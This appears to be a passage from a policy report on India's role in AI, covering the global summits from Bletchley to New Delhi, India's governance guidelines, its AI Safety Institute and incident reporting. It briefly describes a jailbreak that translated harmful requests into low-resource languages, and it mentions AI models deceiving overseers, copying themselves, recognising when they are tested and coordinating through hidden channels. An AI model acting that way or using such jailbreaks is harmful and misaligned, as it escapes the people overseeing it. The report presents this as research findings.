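Emigrants also send a lot of money and knowledge back to India. The World Bank estimates that India received about $129 billion in remittances in 2024, though AI researchers sent very little of that. Their published research is a bigger contribution. When Google published the Transformer paper, for example, anyone in Bengaluru could use it the same day. This contribution is shrinking as the best laboratories publish less. Knowledge that a company keeps secret reaches India only when someone who has it moves back or tells a friend, and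 contracts restrict what employees can share.

*Brain Drain or Brain Bank?* (2011), by Ajay Agrawal, Devesh Kapur, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, used patent citations to estimate how much inventors in India learned from people living near them and from Indians abroad. It found that emigration reduced Indian inventors' access to knowledge on average, but that the diaspora was especially useful for India's most important inventions. Frontier AI might resemble those inventions more than ordinary patents, which would make emigration less harmful to India than the average suggests. However, the patents in the study came from an era when far more of the relevant knowledge was public.

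The prospect of emigrating can also encourage people to study. In *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (2017), Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales argue that the chance of an H-1B visa drew many Indians into computer science. Most never got the visa, and they and the workers who came home when their visas expired helped build India's software industry. If the same is true of AI, a harsher American visa policy could keep more Indian engineers at home but eventually reduce their supply. The argument applies less well to frontier research, because the scarce skill there comes from a few years inside a particular kind of laboratory, and students who never leave India do not acquire it.

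China's experience suggests that researchers stay when there is good work at home. About a third of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2019, and 68% did in 2025, according to The Economist. Among those with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28% over the same period. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. Salaries offered to returnees are part of the explanation, but Chinese universities and companies had also spent heavily on research by then, and American suspicion of Chinese scientists pushed some of them home. India's retention has also risen, from almost nothing to perhaps a fifth, but few Indian employers could hire large numbers of returning specialists.

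The two sides disagree mainly about what the emigrants would have achieved in India. The surveys cannot show this, though they can show how many people left and, with larger samples, how many came back. It would be easy to find out whether Indians who left have started to return, which current migration figures don't show. The Carnegie Endowment traced the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were working in America, and found that 87% were still there in 2025. The Indian group in that sample has only about fifty people, so tracing them through their websites and LinkedIn profiles would take a few days.

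## The New Delhi AI Impact Summit of 2026 and the summits before it

India has few frontier researchers at home, but it has taken part in every global AI summit. Governments have met about once a year since 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Britain organized the first summit to address severe dangers from frontier models. In February 2026, countries from every inhabited continent endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not contain the word "safety". India wanted the summits to move away from their original agenda, but the United States and Britain had begun to move away from it a year earlier.

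### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park, north of London, on November 1 and 2, 2023. India was one of 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior IT minister, argued that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on the internet, which led to toxic content and misinformation, and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He also wanted a coalition of nations, rather than one or two, to decide how to govern AI.

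India was not part of the most practical agreement reached at the Bletchley summit. According to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, countries and companies agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. They did so in a smaller session on the second day, for a group that was mostly American allies and included neither India nor China.

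A month later India hosted a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic countries, and its emphasis was different. The ministers called for fair access to computing, datasets and software, which became the main theme of the 2026 summit.

India did not sign the leaders' declaration at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024, which only ten countries and the EU signed. The next day it signed a ministerial statement with 26 other countries and the EU. Singh and colleagues list India as a notable omission from the summit, which is correct only for the leaders' declaration. The ministerial statement is more specific about danger than the Paris and New Delhi texts that India signed later. It describes models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, deceive their overseers, or copy themselves without permission. The ministers agreed to work out,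 before the next summit, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

The next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, did not produce the thresholds. India shares responsibility for this because Narendra Modi, its prime minister, co-chaired the summit with Emmanuel Macron. Modi called for common standards to address risks, but most of his speech was about access for poorer countries, open-source systems, unbiased datasets and jobs, which he expected AI to change rather than abolish. He also offered to host the next summit.

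India and China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, wanted governments to talk about opportunities and criticised European regulation. Britain complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

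The table uses Singh and colleagues' count of references to AI safety in each summit's main text, with corrected numbers of signatories.

| Summit | What India signed | Signatories of the main text | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The ministerial statement only | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
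| Paris, February 2025 | The statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | 0 |

Word counts are a crude measure of an agenda, since a government can care about a danger and call it something else. But the drop from 14 to 6 came at the Paris summit, before India chaired a summit alone.

### The International AI Safety Report

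Bletchley also led to a regular scientific review, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of what general-purpose AI can do and how it could cause harm. His team published an interim version for Seoul, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and a second on February 3, 2026, two weeks before New Delhi. About 100 experts contribute, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies. The reports summarise the evidence and do not recommend policies.

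India nominated Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras to the panel. Sayash Kapoor, who earned his first degree at IIT Kanpur before moving to Princeton, helped write the 2025 edition. This is a small contribution for a country of India's size, but the panel seat lets India comment on drafts before other governments rely on them.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, supports parts of both the Bletchley and New Delhi agendas. It found that testing models before release had become less reliable, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested. It also found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is probably below 10%. India could have cited the report to support its case for access, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention it.

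### What the New Delhi signatories agreed to

India organised the summit of February 16–21, 2026, around three themes: people, planet and progress. Under them were seven pillars, which it called chakras, each with its own working group. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a short passage on each pillar and mentions at least one voluntary initiative in each.

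| Pillar | Attached initiative | What the signatories do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | Take note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | Recognise its development |
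| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing lessons | Take note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Take note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles, and a playbook on infrastructure | Recognise that the principles "would guide us"; take note of the playbook |

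In diplomatic language, "take note" means a government knows something exists. It is weaker than "welcome" or "endorse" and creates no duty. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the American advisory firm The Asia Group, therefore goes too far when it describes the Charter as "committing nations" to widen access to AI. Countries that wanted to go further could separately endorse the Charter, which is itself voluntary, but by April only 25 countries and organisations had done so.

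In two short paragraphs on security and trust, the signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks" that allow innovation. These paragraphs are compatible with either strict licensing of AI models or no rules at all. The words "risk", "frontier", "governance" and "regulation" do not appear anywhere in the declaration.

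The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of material for testing AI systems in developing countries, according to Singh and colleagues. The final declaration has a Trusted AI Commons that would do much the same job. It is probably the same project with the word "safety" removed from its name.

The signatories promise in the preamble to build a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". The passage on the Charter has a similar condition about national laws. Sovereignty here means that no outside body can tell a country how to govern AI. The word is not used in its looser Indian sense of owning models and chips, which many delegates in New Delhi were talking about.

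The signatories recognise the importance of making AI more affordable, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy" it, but they do not promise any money, chips or model access. In his speech at the summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund, which was not in the declaration. Nolan points out that the declaration also does not address the fact that a few countries and companies hold most of the world's computing power and expertise.

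Governments had settled almost all of the declaration's wording before delegates arrived, but still had to be persuaded to sign. The revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to European delegations on February 10, differs from the final version only in small grammatical corrections.

### The endorsers, including the United States and China

Reports disagree on the number of endorsers because it kept growing after the summit. On February 20, IT minister Vaishnaw expected at least 70. The government released the declaration late the next day with 86 countries and two international organisations (The National, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by February 24, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: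 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, far more than at any earlier summit but slightly less than half of the UN's 193 members. Support was weaker in the regions that India most wanted to speak for. All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan did not endorse it.

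The United States endorsed the declaration on February 21, a day after Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two positions were consistent because the declaration created no global governance. It also lacks the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", both of which were in the title of the Paris statement that the United States had refused to sign.

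China could accept the same text for similar reasons. It has long wanted international agreements on digital technology to protect national sovereignty. Both countries could also gain from the call to spread AI widely. Kratsios was promoting a programme to export American AI systems, and the declaration's support for open-source applications suits Chinese companies, whose open-weight models are popular abroad.

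Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain. It had complained that the Paris statement was vague on governance and weak on national security, and both complaints apply at least as well to the New Delhi statement. Britain may have seen little point in staying out once the United States had signed.

Singh and colleagues take the range of signatories as a sign that India balanced very different approaches to AI. Getting Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and the whole G7 on one list is a real diplomatic achievement, but it is weaker evidence about whether Washington and Beijing can agree on anything difficult.

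China was "all but absent" from the summit, according to Perrigo's *Time* article *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026). One reason was that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. Another was that India and China are strategic rivals, and on February 20 India joined Pax Silica, which aims to reduce dependence on China. The best-known Chinese exhibit was a robot dog that an Indian university had passed off as its own, and the organisers removed the university from the exhibition.

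China therefore endorsed a text that required no concessions from it, and its officials and companies missed most of the informal conversations at the summit. These conversations matter more for safety than the signatures, because Chinese laboratories build the strongest models outside the United States.

### What the companies promised

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on February 19. The Asia Group names eleven of them, none Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian teams Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

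The companies promised to publish anonymised statistics by the next summit on how people use their AI systems, to help governments study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of their models in neglected languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of the G7's work on AI.

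These promises are useful, but the companies made much more demanding ones in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included all seven foreign companies named above and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, but no Indian company.

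The promise on usage statistics requires little new work from the leading laboratories, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of this kind. The promise on languages could do more for safety than its wording suggests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attacks got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, but the weakness arises because developers in general do most of their safety training in the languages for which they have the most data.

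India has a strong interest in this problem because it has 22 official languages and a huge number of chatbot users. But the Indian IT ministry described the aim as effectiveness and high-quality experiences, and left companies "flexibility" over tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). A company could keep the promise by testing whether its model answers farming questions well in Odia, without testing whether it refuses to help with a weapon in that language.

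Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also used the summit to start the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which will do safety research suited to developing countries. Anthropic announced tests of its models on local tasks with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. None of these announcements included testing frontier models for the dangers that India's ministers had described in Seoul.

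### A trade fair or a wider conversation?

Many visitors thought the summit resembled a trade fair. Singh and colleagues count about 600,000 people and more than 300 exhibitors. Perrigo reports closed roads, long queues, delegates who missed their own panels, and a hall that was more than half empty for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government treated the investment pledges as a main result, and Vaishnaw called the summit "a grand success on many fronts".

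A more serious criticism than poor organisation is that the official texts left out what the speakers were warning about. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the audience that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, within five years. According to Nolan, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of it "made it to the official outcome". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, still thought it a good sign that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

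The summit also gave little time to the danger AI poses to India's software workers, who are among the people most exposed to the coding tools that the visiting executives were there to sell. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, power supplies and the effect on artists.

India's defenders reply that most countries do not build frontier models and have more immediate concerns. Health officials in a poor country want to know whether AI can read X-rays cheaply, and they will ignore meetings where rich countries discuss only extinction. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing startup Humane Intelligence, liked the summit's slogan about welfare and happiness for all, and said that no credible Western summit would have used it. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, made a version of this argument for the Indian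 government at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. He said that developing countries had to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in governance, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

This argument is right about expertise. A government with no engineers or computing power cannot check a company's safety claims, so it has to trust the company or another government. Shared tools and training would let more countries judge those claims for themselves. Attendance also supports India's case, since delegations came from more than 100 countries, many of which had never been included in these talks.

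But a declaration can cover both access and safety. In Seoul, India signed a detailed list of severe risks alongside Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines, so developing countries were willing to sign one. The Charter also weakens India's case, because if poorer countries mainly wanted a commitment to access, a document about access should have drawn more than 25 endorsers. The evidence suggests that countries are more willing to sign texts that commit them to little, whatever the subject.

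Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, is sceptical about both agendas. He told Perrigo that the production of frontier systems is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forces those countries to listen to anyone else. This is largely true of how companies train their models but less true of how they sell them, since OpenAI and Anthropic both treat India as one of their most important markets and their chief executives came to New Delhi to make deals. India could have asked the companies for a public account of how they had kept their Seoul commitments. Most of the foreign signatories had already made those promises, so India would have lost very little goodwill by asking.

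India may have judged that even this would annoy Washington when it was repairing relations and joining Pax Silica. Kratsios offered partners a version of sovereignty built on American technology, and said of the infrastructure American companies would supply, "They build it; it's yours." Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, warned in his speech that every government and hospital running AI needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button". Less than four months later, the June order against Anthropic's models supported Mensch's point about models, though Kratsios had been talking about data centres and chips.

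### What has happened since

The summit cost the government Rs 65 crore (about $7.4 million), according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. That is a little over a third of the IndiaAI Mission's revised budget for its first financial year.

The Global AI Impact Commons has made the most visible progress. It records each use of AI in a standard format, with its results, partners, costs and staffing, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. One entry describes Adalat AI's tools for Indian courts, which African countries with similar legal systems are now piloting. Carnegie India, which helped build the collection, warns that the collection needs permanent funding and someone to check new entries. Its scholars also want it to include failures, which is sensible because a ministry can learn little from success stories about what usually goes wrong.

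Progress on the other initiatives is harder to see. In April, two months after the summit, the government division NeGD (2026) was still describing what the Commons and the Charter were meant to do. The usage statistics that the companies promised are not due until the next summit.

India has been slow to follow its own principles on efficient AI. Developers can build data centres there without a full environmental impact assessment, because the 2006 rules do not specifically cover them. The IT ministry's guidelines on green data centres are only advisory. Singh and colleagues argue that India should set binding conditions on water and energy now, while companies are still planning their sites.

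Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the organisers' two priorities as prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but it applies to how people use AI, not to how companies develop it. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, also wants to stress developing countries' participation and governance that works in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

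The Swiss seem keen to keep the 2027 Geneva summit from becoming another trade fair. They expect the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and have ruled that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). They chose Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, until 2025, to lead the preparations. Carnegie India's scholars had suggested in April that Switzerland start talks on an institution like CERN for AI, which would independently audit models for countries that cannot afford to do it themselves. The Swiss government has not adopted the idea, which would suit India well because it combines wider access with the testing that the New Delhi summit left out.

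India is helping with the preparations. Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) reported in October that Swiss president Guy Parmelin had called India a key partner for Geneva after talks with Modi in New Delhi. The office of India's principal scientific adviser then held an official preparatory meeting in Bengaluru with Swissnex, the Swiss science network. Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) lists the subjects as data sharing, energy use in data centres and access to computing. All three come from the New Delhi agenda.

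On November 10, 2026, the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, a separate document that returns to frontier risk. Its signatories describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and say no single state, company or organisation can manage them. The organisers of the Geneva summit will have to decide how much of that language to adopt while keeping the support of the 90 countries that signed in New Delhi.

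## India's AI Governance Guidelines and its AI Safety Institute

The New Delhi Declaration commits its signatories to very little, and India's rules at home also leave most decisions to companies. The government briefly tried a much stricter approach. On March 1, 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling online platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI models to Indian users, according to Nachiappan's *India’s Nimble AI Approach* (2024). Platforms also had to label such models, warn users that the answers could be wrong, and send the ministry status reports. The advisory came weeks before a general election and followed a dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot, whose answer to a question about whether Modi was a fascist had angered the government.

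Startups protested that waiting for permission would hold them back. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, replied that the advisory was meant for large platforms, but the ministry had addressed it to all platforms. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the advisory also left terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet" undefined.

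On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the permission requirement and the status reports. Platforms still had to ensure that people did not use AI tools to produce content that was already unlawful. The ministry reportedly sent the new version to only eight large platforms, including Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, according to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*. An advisory from December 2023 stayed in place, according to the Indian law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*.

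Nachiappan sees the quick reversal as a sign of a nimble government. It was better than keeping a vague rule, but the more serious problem with the original plan was that India had no public body that could test a large model in March 2024. Officials would have had to approve or refuse models based on paperwork.

### The 2025 Guidelines

MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on November 5, 2025. A draft released in January had drawn more than 2,500 comments, and in July the ministry appointed a committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, to write the final text. Its members included Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission, and Amlan Mohanty, who later became Anthropic's head of policy in India.

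The committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and a combined principle of safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these would fit in any country's AI strategy. The third is more distinctive because it favours one side in close cases. Other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

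The committee chose to govern the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, the Reserve Bank would supervise AI in banking, and the medical research council would set expectations for AI in health. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law yet, because existing laws cover many of the harms. Impersonating someone with a deepfake breaks the IT Act and the criminal code, and a company that exaggerates what its AI product can do breaks consumer law.

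The committee did find gaps. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, because some parents abort girls after learning the sex, and the committee wants officials to check whether AI models that read medical scans could be used to get around the ban. The IT Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", including telecom companies and cyber cafes, from liability for what their users post. The committee thought this protection, known as safe harbour, probably does not extend to many AI systems that generate or alter content. It recommended amending the act to define the duties of developers, deployers and users, with liability based on each one's role, the level of risk and the care taken.

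It also proposed two new bodies. A small AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, would coordinate ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The committee described the institute as recently established, but the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from February, lists all three as bodies that the government has yet to set up.

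None of this has legal force. The committee made recommendations to the government and suggested voluntary measures for companies, such as publishing transparency reports, with possible rewards like official certification. It expected some of the measures to become compulsory as the industry matures. It also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, which would rule out routine use of measures like the March 2024 advisory.

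India's AI Governance Guidelines are not binding. Regulators can restrict AI systems under their own laws, as they could before the Guidelines. The Press Information Bureau (2025) therefore overstated the Guidelines' effect when it said in December that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems".

### Severe risks and incident reporting

The committee sorted the risks of AI into six groups: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and national security. It used "systemic risk" to mean disruption to the supply of AI from causes such as market concentration or geopolitics. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models would be a good example. The EU uses the same term for the dangers of the most capable models.

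To guard against loss of control, the committee recommended that a person be able to review or override an AI system at critical points. Where machines act too fast for this, as in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers that stop the system automatically. It also wanted audit trails and regular testing in critical sectors, and warned that AI agents might coordinate through hidden channels.

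These precautions are sensible for a bank or power company installing an AI system, but they do little about dangers that come from the model itself, such as an ability to find and exploit software flaws, because a person who misuses that ability will not install a human check. The committee set no threshold of computing power or tested ability above which developers would have to test a model for safety. Its list of risks also leaves out help with biological and chemical weapons, although India had signed a ministerial statement in Seoul 18 months earlier that named those weapons.

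The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, fed by smaller databases that regulators would run. Organisations could report their own failures in confidence and without fear of penalties, because people hide errors if admitting them brings punishment. Aviation regulators encourage pilots to report mistakes for the same reason. CeRAI, the centre for responsible AI that Ravindran heads, has drafted a reporting framework that includes an authority for the database. The weakness of a voluntary system is that the companies with the most serious failures also have the most to lose by reporting them, even in confidence.

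### The rules that do bind

Some Indian law already applies to AI systems, regardless of the Guidelines. Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days. The committee noted that these requirements cover AI built into cloud services, financial technology or critical infrastructure.

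The newest binding rules cover synthetic media. On February 10, 2026, MeitY amended the rules for intermediaries, and the changes took effect ten days later, during the New Delhi summit. Platforms must label AI-generated images, audio and video that could pass for real, and must remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36. They must also report some offences to the authorities, and platforms that fail to act can lose their safe harbour. The rules were in force on July 30, 2026, the cutoff date for Schwab and colleagues' survey.

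The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in 2023, also limits how developers can use personal data to train models. The government issued the Act's detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties.

The synthetic media rules come closest to regulating AI directly, but they apply to the platforms that carry the content. They do not require a company that trains a model capable of making convincing deepfakes to test it first.

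### The AI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on January 30, 2025. It uses a hub-and-spoke structure, with a small central office coordinating research at universities and other partners. This makes sense for a country whose experts work at many institutions, and it costs less than building a laboratory. But Britain's institute employs its own engineers to test frontier models, and a network of professors with separate grants would struggle to do the same at short notice.

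The institute belongs to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, which had already begun funding research projects in 2024. IIT Jodhpur worked on machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), IIT Roorkee on synthetic data, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur on reducing bias. These projects can produce useful tools for Indian developers, but they do not test foreign models for dangerous abilities.

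This work has a very small budget. In the December 2024 breakdown of the mission's budget, the Safe and Trusted AI pillar had Rs 20.46 crore (about $2.3 million) for five years, or 0.2% of the total, while compute had 223 times as much. Britain gave £100 million in initial funding to the team that became its institute.

The committee gave the institute many more jobs than one would expect from its budget. The institute is meant to test AI systems for risks, draft standards and testing methods, study possible effects on jobs and privacy, train officials, and advise regulators and companies. The committee named no model that the institute had tested, and the work it described as under way was tool-building in the funded projects.

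The institute also has no legal right to see a model before release. Britain's institute has no such right either, but developers voluntarily submit models for it to test because they value its expertise. India's institute, with a few million dollars, has less to offer them. It may or may not be among the few unnamed Indian organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

India was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024, before India had an institute. The committee wants the Indian institute to represent the country in the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is a member, so a country does not need a large AI industry to join. Through joint testing, membership would give Indian researchers experience they would otherwise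 have to build up alone.

### India among twenty AI middle powers

In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues published the best available comparison of India's rules with those of other AI middle powers. They covered 19 countries and territories plus the EU, and read the original texts of laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills.

Schwab and colleagues included a document if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a risk specific to such models. They recorded every passage on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses or abilities, or reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too. An AI model helped extract the passages, a researcher checked each one against the source, and outside experts reviewed the results for each country.

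They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22%) were in binding law, more than half of them in the EU and Brazil. According to their abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to test their models. But the body of the paper also counts an article of South Korea's 2025 AI act as a binding testing provision for developers. Either way, India has no such requirement.

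Schwab and colleagues' sample includes nine Indian documents containing 20 provisions. Only one document, the February 2026 rules on synthetic media, is binding, and it contains one of the 20 provisions. The sample classifies the Guidelines as a strategy. India's provisions cover all four subjects, but only one concerns assessing large-scale risks. Schwab and colleagues describe India's AI Safety Institute as having no enforcement powers, like every other such institute in the sample outside the EU.

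India does best on incident reporting, where it has five provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. The table applies the last two criteria, deadlines and consequences, to India.

| Indian provision | Deadline | Consequence for not reporting | Status |
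|---|---|---|---|
| National AI incident database | None | None, by design | Proposed in the Guidelines |
| Incident reporting for banks | Depends on severity, in principle | Lenient, to encourage openness | Proposed by a Reserve Bank committee |
| CERT-In guidance (two documents) | Six hours | None stated | Guidance |
| Synthetic media rules | None | Loss of safe harbour | Binding |

India has all the parts of a working system, but they are spread across different documents. Some of the five provisions set a six-hour deadline and another sets a penalty, but none sets both. None of the five applies to the company that built the model.

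Schwab and colleagues studied what the documents require, not what companies do in response, and they left out defence and national security. They also left out general laws that do not single out this kind of AI, so their count of one binding document understates how much Indian law affects AI companies. For example, the 2022 CERT-In directions are compulsory, and breaking them is an offence. But these general laws mostly apply after an attack or a privacy breach, and a model can have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses it.

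### If a foreign model proved dangerous

Suppose an American company sells a model to Indian banks and software firms over the internet, and a researcher in Chennai finds that the model can break into a power grid's control systems with little human help. Nobody has used it this way yet.

The first to find the problem would most likely be the developer, through its own tests, or the British or American institute, if the company had given it early access. The Indian institute could test the model as an ordinary paying customer, but the model's safeguards might hide what it can do. An independent researcher could find the problem by luck or skill, as in this example, but would have no official channel designed for reporting it. The six-hour rule would not apply because nothing has gone wrong yet.

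| Indian body | Detect the ability | Demand information | Restrict the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Possibly, with enough staff and access | No | No |
| CERT-In | Mainly after an attack | Yes, for cybersecurity purposes | Could warn users and order protective steps |
| Reserve Bank | Through the banks it supervises | From those banks | Within those banks |
| MeitY | Through the Safety Institute | Uncertain if the developer is not an intermediary | Could block websites and apps |

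CERT-In has the best legal claim to information because the IT Act lets it demand this from service providers, companies and others. The developer might have an office in Bengaluru or New Delhi, which would make a refusal awkward. But CERT-In's job is to handle attacks, and a company could argue that a laboratory finding is not an incident. Even if the company complied, Indian officials would need people who could judge the test results.

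MeitY has the strongest power to restrict the model. The IT Act lets the government block public access to online services to protect national security or public order, as it did with TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020. The government could block a chatbot's website quickly, but blocking a model that hundreds of Indian companies reach through foreign cloud services would be much harder and would also interrupt their ordinary work. If the model were open-weight, the government could order Indian hosts to take it down, but people would keep the copies they had downloaded.

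Public bodies can stop using a model more easily. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, and the Reserve Bank could tell banks to suspend a particular system. Neither step would stop a criminal from using a model.

Other governments could act more directly. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. Schwab and colleagues point out that other countries can share their incident records with the office and rely on its powers. The American government can act fastest, as it showed in June, but it would act in its own interests.

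The main weakness in the committee's argument that existing law is enough for now is that it gives Indian officials few ways to learn about a dangerous model before it causes harm. Existing law works reasonably well for fraud, fake videos and misleading advertisements, because someone has already done something illegal. The committee could reply that India cannot control how foreign companies train their models, and that mandatory approvals would slow down Indian startups. Both points are fair, but India could require information about models without requiring approval for them.

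India could amend the IT Act to require any company selling a very capable model in India to give the Safety Institute its safety test results and report serious new dangers within a fixed time. A high capability threshold would exempt every Indian developer for now. Companies that sell in Europe already prepare much of this material for the AI Office, so sending India a copy would take little extra work. An American company might still refuse, but it would risk losing a large market. The institute would need a much larger budget to use this material, though even ten times the pillar's current allocation would be only about 2% of the mission's total.

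## India's positions on military AI and in the UN

India's AI Governance Guidelines cover civilian uses. India's position on weapons is easier to follow at the United Nations, where governments vote on military AI every autumn and India usually publishes its reasons. Between 2023 and 2025, India went from opposing a resolution on autonomous weapons to supporting one, while the United States moved the other way.

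### Three votes on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without further action by a person. Austria has led a resolution on them each year since 2023. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. These resolutions are not binding, but they can start new talks.

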